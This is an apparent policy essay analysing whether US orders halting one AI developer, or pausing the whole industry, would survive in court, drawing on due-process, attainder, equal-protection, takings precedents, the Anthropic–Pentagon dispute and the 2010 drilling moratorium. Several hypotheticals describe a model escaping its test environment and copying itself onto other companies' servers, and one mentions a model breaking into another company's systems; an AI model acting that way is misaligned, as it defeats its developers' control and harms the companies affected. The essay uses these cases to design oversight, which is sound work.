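If China is six months behind and keeps its present speed, a six-month pause by American companies would eliminate their lead. If having no new models to copy halved China's speed, the same pause would leave a lead of three months. At the low end, with a four-month lag and no loss of speed, China would be two months ahead when American companies resumed.

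The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could end its pause early if China came close. It also argues that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so racing ahead may give China better models. If companies improved their security during a pause, the United States might end up with a larger lead. thezvi goes further than Amodei and thinks the American lead is big enough to make the objection manageable.

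China might also choose to slow down, but neither government showed much interest in September. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's development. An American pause would therefore probably begin without China. How long it could safely last would depend on how quickly officials could detect that Chinese developers were catching up, and on whether American companies could restart before the Chinese developers caught up.

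## Could an order against one developer survive in court?

An order halting one AI developer would probably survive in an American court if a statute authorized it, officials had evidence about that company's model, and the company had a chance to respond. The developer would object to being singled out, but courts rarely strike down government action for that reason alone. Officials are more likely to lose because they skipped a hearing, documented their decision poorly or wanted to punish a critic.

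### When a company must get a hearing

American law on hearings starts from two disputes in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving a street, based on how much the work benefited each property. The owners could submit written objections, but the council approved the charges without letting them argue their case. The Supreme Court held that this denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the government takes someone's liberty or property.

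In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent, and the Court held that no owner was entitled to a hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule covers more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct say in it, and that their protection is their political power over the officials who make it. He distinguished the paving case because it had affected a small number of people, each for individual reasons.

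An order against one developer resembles the paving charges because it depends on disputed facts about one company's model. The developer usually knows those facts best, so a hearing can prevent mistakes and is also fairer to the company.

### Halting first and hearing later

The government normally has to hold a hearing before it acts, but the Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it let the city seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterward. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine at once if it put the public in immediate danger. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days.

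A bank president lost a similar case in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). After a grand jury indicted him, the FDIC suspended him without first holding a hearing. The law gave officials up to 90 days to hear his objections and decide. The Court accepted the delay partly because an independent grand jury had already found probable cause to charge him.

Courts decide such cases using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the company stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that further safeguards would prevent, and the government's interest in acting without those safeguards.

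The FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test. A company could get a decision within 30 days of asking for a hearing, and a referral from an outside assessor could provide some of the independent support for an order that the grand jury's indictment provided for the FDIC's. The AI Kill Switch Act is weaker, because a company's request for reconsideration fails if the Secretary does not answer it.

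The most useful recent ruling is *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, which Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Defense Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on a public list of "Chinese military companies" without first showing it the evidence. The court held that the listing required due process because it hurt Hesai's reputation and barred it from some federal contracts. The department therefore had to tell Hesai what it planned, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company reply, at least in writing. Officials could postpone these steps only if they showed a specific need. A halt on selling a finished AI model would take much more from a developer than the listing took from Hesai.

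The department argued that a company with advance warning might hide its ties to China by moving assets into new companies. Garcia answered that officials had not explained how Hesai, which was publicly traded and already on the list, would do this. He contrasted this with an older case in which the government lawfully seized a yacht without notice because its owner could have moved or hidden it.

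A developer with a day's warning could copy a model's weights to servers abroad, much as the owner could have moved the yacht. But officials would need some reason to think this particular company would do so. If a model were already spreading through other companies' computers, the urgency would be obvious. If the danger were a weakness that attackers might eventually exploit, officials would usually have time to send the company the evidence and wait a day or two for a reply. Anthropic says it got 90 minutes and no details in June 2026, though officials dispute this. An order on those terms would be hard to defend under the *Hesai* standard unless the government could show that someone was already exploiting the jailbreak.

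### Statutes that punish a named company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that find a particular person guilty and impose punishment without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom a congressman had accused of subversion.

A law can single out one person without being a bill of attainder. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Court upheld a law that put only Richard Nixon's presidential papers and tapes in government custody. It called him "a legitimate class of one" because only his materials were in immediate danger of destruction. The Court asked whether the law imposed a historically recognized punishment, whether it reasonably served a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress had meant to punish.

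The D.C. Circuit applied these tests to a technology company in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018). Congress had banned federal agencies from using the products of Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. The court upheld the ban as a way to protect government networks from Russian intrusion. Kaspersky had lost one large customer, the federal government, but could still sell to everyone else.

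A company did win in *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002). After a leak shut down a nuclear reactor near New York City in 2000, the state legislature declared that the reactor's owner, Consolidated Edison, had failed to take reasonable care, and barred it from passing the costs of the shutdown on to its customers. A federal appeals court struck down the law as a bill of attainder because legislators had judged the company at fault and punished it themselves. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban on such bills protects corporations, but the appeals court held that it does.

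By analogy, Congress would run a serious risk of losing in court if it passed a law that named OpenAI, blamed it for the Hugging Face breach and barred it from training models for five years. A law that stopped one model until its developer repaired a known fault would be much safer, because the developer could end the restriction by making the repair.

The ban applies to legislatures, so a standby law largely avoids it. Congress would set a general condition without judging any company, an official would later decide whether a developer met it, and a court could review that decision. Congress could still risk violating the ban by writing a condition that only one company's past conduct could satisfy, such as having trained a model that broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

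### Equal protection for a "class of one"

Equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified unequal treatment, usually concerns groups, but one person can also claim it. When Grace Olech asked an Illinois village to connect her home to the water supply, the village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, though it had asked her neighbors for 15 feet. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one". Such a plaintiff must show that officials intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for doing so.

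The Court narrowed the idea in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), holding that government employees cannot bring such claims against their employer. It reasoned that some decisions depend on so many individual judgments that unequal results are unavoidable. It gave the example of a speeding driver, who cannot bring a claim just because a police officer chose him at random and let others go.

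A halted developer would probably lose a class-of-one claim. It would have to show that a rival was alike in every relevant way, and with three leading developers, government lawyers could point to some difference in their models, safeguards or customers. Almost any plausible reason would satisfy the court. The government would also cite *Engquist* and argue that an emergency order depends on individual judgment.

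The developer would have the best chance of defeating the order under a law with a precise standard. Suppose a statute let officials halt any model that scored above 70 on an official test of hacking ability, and two companies' models scored 74 and 75. If officials halted only the first, they would have to explain what made it different. A vague law would make the two models harder to compare, so clear standards help companies challenge an order as well as protecting them before one is issued.

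### Unexplained differences between rivals

A developer would do better under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs federal agencies. It lets courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges must normally assess only the reasons an agency gave when it acted, so government lawyers cannot defend a decision with new reasons later.

Courts require agencies to treat similar cases alike or explain why they did not. *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965) arose from rigged television quiz shows. The Federal Communications Commission refused to renew a radio station's license because its owners had produced such shows, but it renewed the licenses of NBC, the network that had broadcast them. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back and told the agency to explain the difference. The agency could still refuse the renewal if it justified treating the station differently.

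The government's best answer is *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered a maker of car parts to stop unlawful price discrimination. The company said it would suffer badly unless the order was postponed until its competitors faced the same restriction. The Supreme Court refused to postpone it, because the agency could choose to proceed against one company first unless it clearly abused that discretion.

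Together, these cases let officials start with one developer but make it risky to ignore evidence about the others. An agency can explain that it has not yet examined a rival's model, but if it has tested both models and found the same danger in each, it must give a reason for halting only one. This gives officials an incentive not to test rivals' models, which a statute could correct by requiring them to test comparable models soon after an order.

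None of this would have helped Anthropic much in June 2026. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional claims or argued that the department had exceeded its powers, but it could not have brought the ordinary claim that the department had treated rivals better without explaining why.

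### Punishment for speech

The First Amendment bars officials from using a lawful power to punish someone for criticizing them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's insurance regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim go forward, holding that officials may criticize a group but may not use their regulatory power to make others drop it for its views.

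A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without that motive, not just that it could have.

Nearly every leading developer comments publicly on AI policy, so most could at least allege that a halt was retaliation for their comments. The allegation would be weak if the order followed a real incident and relied on technical findings by staff uninvolved in any dispute with the company. It would be much stronger if officials had insulted the company before looking for evidence.

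### TikTok: a statute that named one company

In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. The law barred American companies from distributing or maintaining the app unless ByteDance sold it. The D.C. Circuit had rejected attainder and equal protection claims, and the Supreme Court considered only whether the law violated the right to free speech.

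TikTok argued that Congress had unfairly singled it out. The justices accepted that such treatment calls for scrutiny, but found it justified because TikTok had some 170 million American users and China could potentially use its control over ByteDance to obtain sensitive data about them. They also stressed that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis.

The decision helps a government that can identify a danger unique to one developer, such as a model that has already escaped from its test environment. It helps much less if the danger is a level of capability that two or three companies have reached. An AI developer would also be challenging an official who might have studied the company for only a day before issuing an emergency order, whereas Congress had studied TikTok for years and voted on the law.

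### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest test so far of an executive order against one American AI developer. The Pentagon wanted contract terms allowing it to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to permit their use in lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened either to label it a "supply-chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security.

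On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave some agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the label and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he signed the formal papers, which relied on Section 3252, a military procurement law, and Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

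| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the Section 3252 label and both officials' February directives |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the Section 4713 label but agreed to decide the case quickly |
| August 27 | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and permanently blocked the Section 3252 label and the directives |
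| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the Section 4713 label by two votes to one |

The August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) shows many ways an order against a single firm can fail. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, written on the first business day after Hegseth announced his decision. It warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic has no access to its models once they are running on military systems, and the government later dropped the claim. Judge Rita Lin found that the company could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had asked it first. Officials had not shown that the matter was too urgent for them to ask.

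The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company, and its memo linked that distrust to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the Pentagon had retaliated against protected speech. The day after Hegseth signed the label, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which suggested that he did not regard the company as a saboteur.

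The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. The law required officials to consider less intrusive measures and describe them to Congress, but they only declared that none were available. Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but the official negotiating the contract wrote it instead. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

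The D.C. Circuit reached a different result on largely the same facts. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that Section 4713 requires no hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because the case involved national security. They relied on evidence that Claude had refused questions from some researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had questioned a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent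 under both laws.

The different wording explains why the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's authority, but not about its motives. The D.C. Circuit attributed the label to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. Lin had considered the label together with the angry public posts and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed one formal order. An official who wants to punish a company may therefore do better in court by issuing a narrow order and making no public statements about it.

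The rulings on procedure are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit majority treated it as harmless error that the Pentagon acted without first following the required steps. Less than six weeks earlier, in the *Hesai* case, Garcia had written for the same court that a complete failure to follow required procedures is not harmless if there is any doubt about its effect. Anthropic seems to have had at least as much to say as Hesai, since it could have corrected the Pentagon's basic misunderstanding of its technology.

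On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and called the label's justification a "sham process", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

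Going into December 2026, the request was still pending, the Section 3252 label was still blocked and the Section 4713 label was still in force. The government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Contractors had to keep treating the Section 4713 label as binding, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advised.

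Both cases concern what the government buys, and officials have more freedom there than they would in stopping a company from serving anyone. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label, it described Anthropic's potential loss as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). Judges could hardly say that of an order stopping all the company's sales. But the government would have a stronger interest if a model were actually causing harm.

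The litigation also shows that courts may be too slow to protect a halted developer. Lin issued her temporary injunction quickly, 17 days after Anthropic sued, but her final ruling took 171 days. If Anthropic had sued on the first day of the 18-day Fable 5 halt and won just as quickly, customers would have had the model back one day sooner. In a longer halt, a rival 1.6 months behind could overtake the company well before a final ruling. The Administrative Procedure Act does not let a court award damages for the lost time, so a hearing within days may help a developer more than a later victory.

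### What would make an order defensible?

Suppose one developer's model escapes from its test environment and copies itself onto another company's servers, and two rivals have models of similar ability. An official who wants to halt only the first developer needs a general standard, written before the incident. A statute might allow a halt when a model has operated outside its developer's control and the developer cannot show that it has fixed the cause. This standard names no developer and gives the company a specific claim to disprove.

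The official must then make findings about what this company's model did, how it escaped, and why the same thing could happen again. A finding that officials no longer trust the company would be much weaker. The order should cover only the activity that creates the danger and state what the developer must do to end it, because a halt that outlasts the danger looks like a punishment.

The official should compile the record before announcing the decision. It should contain the technical evidence, the company's reply and the milder measures officials considered, such as repairing the test environment under supervision. Someone with no stake in a dispute with the company should write the assessment. In a real emergency the record could be a few pages long, provided the official explained in it why the decision could not wait and the company got a hearing within days. Officials can withhold classified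 evidence, but under *Hesai* they must normally disclose the rest.

Finally, the official should explain why the order spares the two rivals. Perhaps their models failed to escape in the same test, or the rivals had already closed the gap that the first model used. If officials have not yet examined those models, the order can say so and set a date for testing them. Under *Moog*, a court would probably accept this at first, but the explanation would become less convincing as weeks passed without tests. No single doctrine requires such an explanation in every case, but it would give a court a rational basis for the unequal treatment, satisfy the demand for reasons in *Melody Music*, and make it harder for the company to argue that officials had chosen it because of what it said.

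## Could an industry-wide pause survive in court?

An industry-wide pause ordered today would probably fail in an American court, because no statute clearly gives an official the power to impose one. A new statute could grant that power, but officials would still have to explain why one developer's accident justified stopping all the others.

An industry-wide pause avoids most of the objections to an order against one company. If the pause binds every developer above a threshold, no company can easily claim that officials spared its rivals or that Congress convicted it without a trial. Courts rarely require individual hearings on general rules, although a judge might hesitate when the rule binds only three companies. But the government claims far more power when it pauses the industry than when it halts one developer, and it stops companies that did nothing wrong. Judges will therefore ask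 where that power comes from and what evidence the government has about the companies that had no accident.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither granted it.

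Truman's order covered most of an industry, but this breadth did not help him, and his case was weaker because Congress had already considered the subject. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize businesses during labor disputes. Two later laws allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but officials admitted that they had not met those conditions. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose procedure the government called too slow for the crisis.

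Courts still judge presidential power by the framework in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Congress has been largely silent on halting AI, so the president's power to order a pause now would be uncertain. The FRONTIER Act would allow halts of one developer at a time and restrict the use of other laws for the same purpose. If Congress passed it, the president's power to order an industry-wide pause would be at its weakest.

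### Large powers and vague laws

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not allow the president to impose tariffs. The 1977 law lets a president who has declared a national emergency "regulate" or "prohibit" certain foreign transactions. President Trump had used it to put tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. Six justices held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them.

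Three of the six, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to point to clear authorization from Congress, not vague statutory language, when it claims a power of great economic and political importance. Roberts rejected an exception for emergency laws. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so this part of the opinion is not binding precedent, as Dorsey & Whitney's *Feb 20 Supreme Court Update* notes. But majorities of the Court had already used the doctrine to block a vaccine mandate covering 84 million workers in 2022 and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt in 2023.

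A court would almost certainly treat a six-month stop at companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars as a major question. The government's best defense might be to present the pause as a matter of national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters in the tariff case, wanted to exempt foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine.

The emergency powers law supports a pause better than it supports a tariff in one respect, because it expressly allows the president to "prohibit". But the threat must come mainly from outside the United States, and the president can act only on property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The law would usually not cover an American company that creates the danger at home by training a model on its own chips. The government could argue that a developer's foreign shareholders satisfy the foreign-interest requirement,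 since the law says "any interest". Judges would probably distrust the claim that foreign shareholdings allow the president to stop American research.

### Does the government already have the power?

The AI Futures Project claims that the government could make companies slow down today "with essentially no further preparation". It suggests using the Defense Production Act to control the supply of computing power, but it does not explain how that law or any other would authorize a pause. It also concedes that a new agency with power to compel audits may need an act of Congress. The claim is more convincing as a practical point than a legal one, because officials could write a simple order and check whether companies obeyed it, but they would still need legal authority to issue it.

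A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post replied that no such authority exists. The commenter considered the Defense Production Act the most likely alternative to the emergency powers law, because it lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. But the act's purpose is to make factories produce more of what the military needs. The commenter argued that using it to make data centers do less would be new and contrary to that purpose, and that courts would reject it.

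Governments have used allocation powers to stop an industry before. In October 1942 the War Production Board, acting under a similar wartime law, closed America's nonessential gold mines, hoping their miners and equipment would move to copper and other metals the military needed. The order stopped one activity to supply another, which a pause meant only to prevent dangerous research would not do.

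By this reasoning, the AI Futures Project's rule that developers use 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers resembles an allocation more than a full pause does. Officials would still have to explain how serving those customers helped national defense. The Act also restricts control over the general civilian market for a material unless the material is scarce and essential to defense. A 2023 Biden administration order used the Act for a much milder purpose, requiring developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no court ruled on it.

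Export controls are a stronger basis for a general stop on releases. The Commerce Department could extend the license requirement it imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 to every model above a threshold. In January 2025 it wrote a general rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but it abandoned the rule that May. Developers could not bring the usual claim that officials had failed to give good reasons, just as Anthropic could not in June. But export law covers only what goes abroad or reaches foreigners, so while it could keep foreign researchers away from a project, Americans could still train a model in an American data center.

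In an emergency, a new law and the rules to enforce it would take less time than the four to six years the same reader estimated. That estimate included 12 to 24 months for an agency to publish a draft rule, collect comments and reply to them, but agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause. Congress passed its pandemic relief law within weeks, and the Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico 38 days after an accident on an oil rig.

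### One rig and 33 wells

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP, killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from the well for almost three months. President Barack Obama gave Interior Secretary Ken Salazar 30 days to recommend new safety measures. On May 28, Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His order stopped work on 33 wells and blocked new permits, but wells already producing oil could continue. At least 19 companies besides BP were operating deepwater rigs.

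The government leases the seabed to oil companies, and Salazar could rely on a federal law that expressly allows the government to suspend "any operation or activity" under a lease or permit that threatens serious harm. No comparable law covers AI, and developers do not train their models on property leased from the government.

The companies that sued were mostly suppliers. Hornbeck Offshore Services owned vessels that supported the rigs, and about 40 other companies joined its lawsuit. In AI, a cloud provider or chip seller might similarly challenge a pause that the developers had accepted.

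On June 22, 15 days after Hornbeck sued, Judge Feldman blocked the moratorium (*Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, 2010). He found that the department had studied the accident but had not analyzed the danger from the 33 wells it stopped. Most of the rigs had passed inspections since the explosion. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. He also saw no sign that Salazar had considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety rules.

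The department was also inconsistent about which drilling was dangerous. Its safety report discussed risks in water deeper than 1,000 feet, but the moratorium applied from 500 feet. The report claimed that seven experts had reviewed its recommendations, but most of them had never agreed to a blanket moratorium. They had seen a draft that would have stopped only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet.

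Environmental lawyers thought the judge had asked for too much. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) argued that he had ignored the emergency and Congress's instruction to suspend drilling when necessary. David Guest, a lawyer quoted in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, also used an aviation comparison, saying that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the whole fleet until it knew the cause.

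Guest's comparison is better than the judge's if the rigs shared the part that failed. All 747s have much the same design, so a crash caused by a broken part is evidence that the others may be unsafe. It is much weaker evidence about aircraft of a different design, and a crash caused by a drunk pilot is no evidence about other aircraft at all. Salazar's one-page order in May did not explain which of these situations applied to the drilling industry.

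### The second moratorium

Salazar replaced his order on July 12 with a memo of more than 20 pages. The Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) focused on blowout preventers, the valves that are supposed to seal a well if its crew loses control of it.

| | May 28 order | July 12 order |
|---|---|---|
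| What it stopped | New wells in water deeper than 500 feet | New wells drilled with blowout preventers on the seabed or on floating rigs |
| Evidence about other rigs | Little analysis | Shared equipment, poor plans for containing a blowout, and too few ships to clean up another spill |
| Alternatives | None discussed | Three rejected, with reasons |
| End date | After six months | November 30, or earlier if the dangers eased |
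| Result in court | Blocked on June 22 | Salazar lifted it before any ruling on its merits |

A few companies made the blowout preventers for the whole industry and used standard parts. New tests on the preventers at BP's relief wells had also found faults, which suggested that the old tests were inadequate. Inspectors had found no violations on 27 of the 29 rigs they checked, but Salazar gave little weight to that result because the Deepwater Horizon had passed its last inspections too.

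The memo also argued that nobody could deal with another blowout. Oil executives had admitted to Congress that the industry was not prepared to stop one in deep water, and a House subcommittee had found that five major companies' plans were no better than BP's. BP had claimed it could skim 491,721 barrels a day, but it was averaging fewer than 900. Even if a rig was no more likely to have an accident than before, an accident could now do more damage because the ships that might respond were already busy.

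Salazar accepted that the suspension would seriously hurt workers. He considered letting lower-risk wells restart early but said he did not yet know enough to set the conditions. According to Legal Planet's *Interior hits the pause button again* (2010), the new explanation should satisfy a court. The judge who had blocked the first order was less convinced, because almost everything in the memo rested on information the department could have used in May.

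*Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013) describes the new order as the same as the old one "in scope and substance". The judge held the department in contempt for evading his injunction and ordered it to pay about $530,000 in legal costs. An appeals court reversed the contempt ruling two to one, because the injunction had faulted only the department's explanation and did not forbid another moratorium. Hornbeck had also argued that the law did not allow a six-month stop on all drilling, but no court decided that question.

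Winning in court did Hornbeck little good. Within a week of the ruling, officials told oil companies that they would issue another moratorium, so restarting work made little sense. They issued the new order 20 days after the injunction. An AI developer that defeated a pause only because officials had explained it badly could expect a similar result. Southwick wrote that an injunction based on a lack of legal authority would have made "a very different case", since officials cannot fix that by explaining the order better.

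Salazar ended the moratorium on October 12, seven weeks early. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar*, a press release, attributed the decision to new safety rules, better equipment for containing a blowout, and the sealing of BP's well, which had freed the cleanup ships. Under the department's *Decision Memorandum*, each operator had to meet new conditions before the department would approve a well, and the first approval did not come until February 2011.

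The drilling moratorium's effect on employment remains uncertain. In September 2010 a group of federal agencies estimated that it would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs in the Gulf region. The economist Joseph Aldy compared employment across the region in a 2014 study and found that it had risen in the Louisiana coastal parishes most dependent on oil. His figures combine the effects of the spill, the cleanup and the moratorium, so hiring for the cleanup may have hidden jobs lost to the moratorium. An AI pause would involve no comparable cleanup hiring, so any job losses would be easier to see.

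### What would show that other developers' models are dangerous?

Suppose a model escapes from one developer's test environment, and officials want to stop all three leading developers. The drilling case suggests that the best evidence would be a cause common to all three, such as a flaw in software that they all use to isolate their tests. If the model escaped because an employee entered the wrong setting, the other two developers may not face the same danger.

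Officials could also try to reproduce the failure. If rivals' models tried to escape when testers put them in the same situation, a judge could no longer say that the government had looked at only one company. If the escaped model had passed the companies' existing safety tests, as the Deepwater Horizon had passed its inspections, rivals would have a weak defense in saying that their models had passed them too. Government lawyers could also use the companies' own statements, much as Salazar used the oil executives' testimony. Amodei, for example, has written that similar but less serious incidents have happened across the industry.

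Officials could also justify a pause with evidence that no developer could find and delete copies of a model that had spread to other companies' computers. They would not then have to prove that every model was likely to escape, but the argument would cover only models capable of spreading in that way.

The evidence should also determine the scope of the order. A flaw in shared software justifies stopping the companies that use it until they install a fix, which might take only days. If a technical report describes dangers in models trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations, an order that starts at 10²⁶ repeats Salazar's mistake with the 500-foot line by covering cases the report doesn't address.

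After a serious accident, officials may not know the cause for weeks. Salazar argued that this ignorance was dangerous because other operators might be doing whatever BP had done. The argument is reasonable for a short time, but it would justify stopping the whole industry after any unexplained incident. A court would be more likely to accept it if the official had begun an investigation and set a date for ending the pause.

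A pause triggered by capability would depend less on this reasoning. If official tests found the same dangerous ability in all three companies' models, the government would have direct evidence about each company.

### Would the government have to pay for a pause?

The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a rule that restricts property too severely can count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe sought payment because planners had stopped most building for 32 months while writing new rules. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, even if it stops all use of the land while it lasts. Courts must consider how much the owners lost, what they had reasonably expected when they invested, and what kind of action the government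 took.

The Court worried that officials who had to pay for every delay would rush their decisions. It also saw some fairness in a moratorium that burdened and protected all the landowners together, which is a point in favor of a general AI pause over an order against one firm. But it suggested that judges should be especially skeptical of a moratorium longer than a year.

A six-month pause on training would probably not require compensation if developers could keep selling existing models. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a 1942 wartime order that closed gold mines for more than two years was not a taking, so the owners received nothing. A start-up with no finished product would have a stronger claim than a company with large sales, because it would lose all its income. Even a successful claim would normally bring money and leave the pause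 in place.

### What a standby law would have to say

A standby law for an industry-wide pause would have to say explicitly that an official may suspend the training, internal use or release of AI models by every developer that meets a stated description. A general power to "regulate" AI or respond to emergencies would invite the objection that defeated the tariffs. The law must also give the official a standard to follow, because Congress cannot hand over its power without guidance. The Supreme Court rarely strikes down a law for lacking such a standard.

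To avoid the flaw in the May 2010 order, Congress could require officials to find in writing that the danger extends beyond the developer that had the accident. They would have to identify what the companies' models have in common, explain why the threshold matches the danger, and say why separate orders or a quick repair would not be enough. A company could apply to leave the pause early by proving that its models lacked the shared fault. Salazar rejected early exits because he did not know what conditions to set, but Congress could require officials to publish them within, say, 30 days.

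A 90-day pause, renewable only on new evidence, would also be easier to defend than an open-ended one. A one-year limit that only Congress could extend would keep the pause within the period that the Court treated less skeptically in *Tahoe-Sierra*.

Congress cannot write the evidence for a pause into law in advance, but it can give officials the power to collect it. They would need the right to test every leading developer's models before an emergency and to demand records from all of these developers after any one of them has an accident. Otherwise, an official with only days to decide would know a lot about the model that escaped but almost nothing about other developers' models.

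## When should a halt spread from one developer to the others?

A halt should spread from one AI developer to another when there is good reason to think the cause of the first developer's problem also exists at the second. After a death or a crash, medical and aviation regulators often look for the cause and halt everything that shares it, whether that is one research institute, one type of aircraft or every flight in the country.

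### Two halts in gene therapy

Gene therapy puts a working gene into a patient's cells, usually using a modified virus called a vector. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania after his immune system reacted violently to the vector. The following January the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees American drug trials, stopped all the trials at the university's gene therapy institute. Its inspectors had found that researchers treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and that they had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients.

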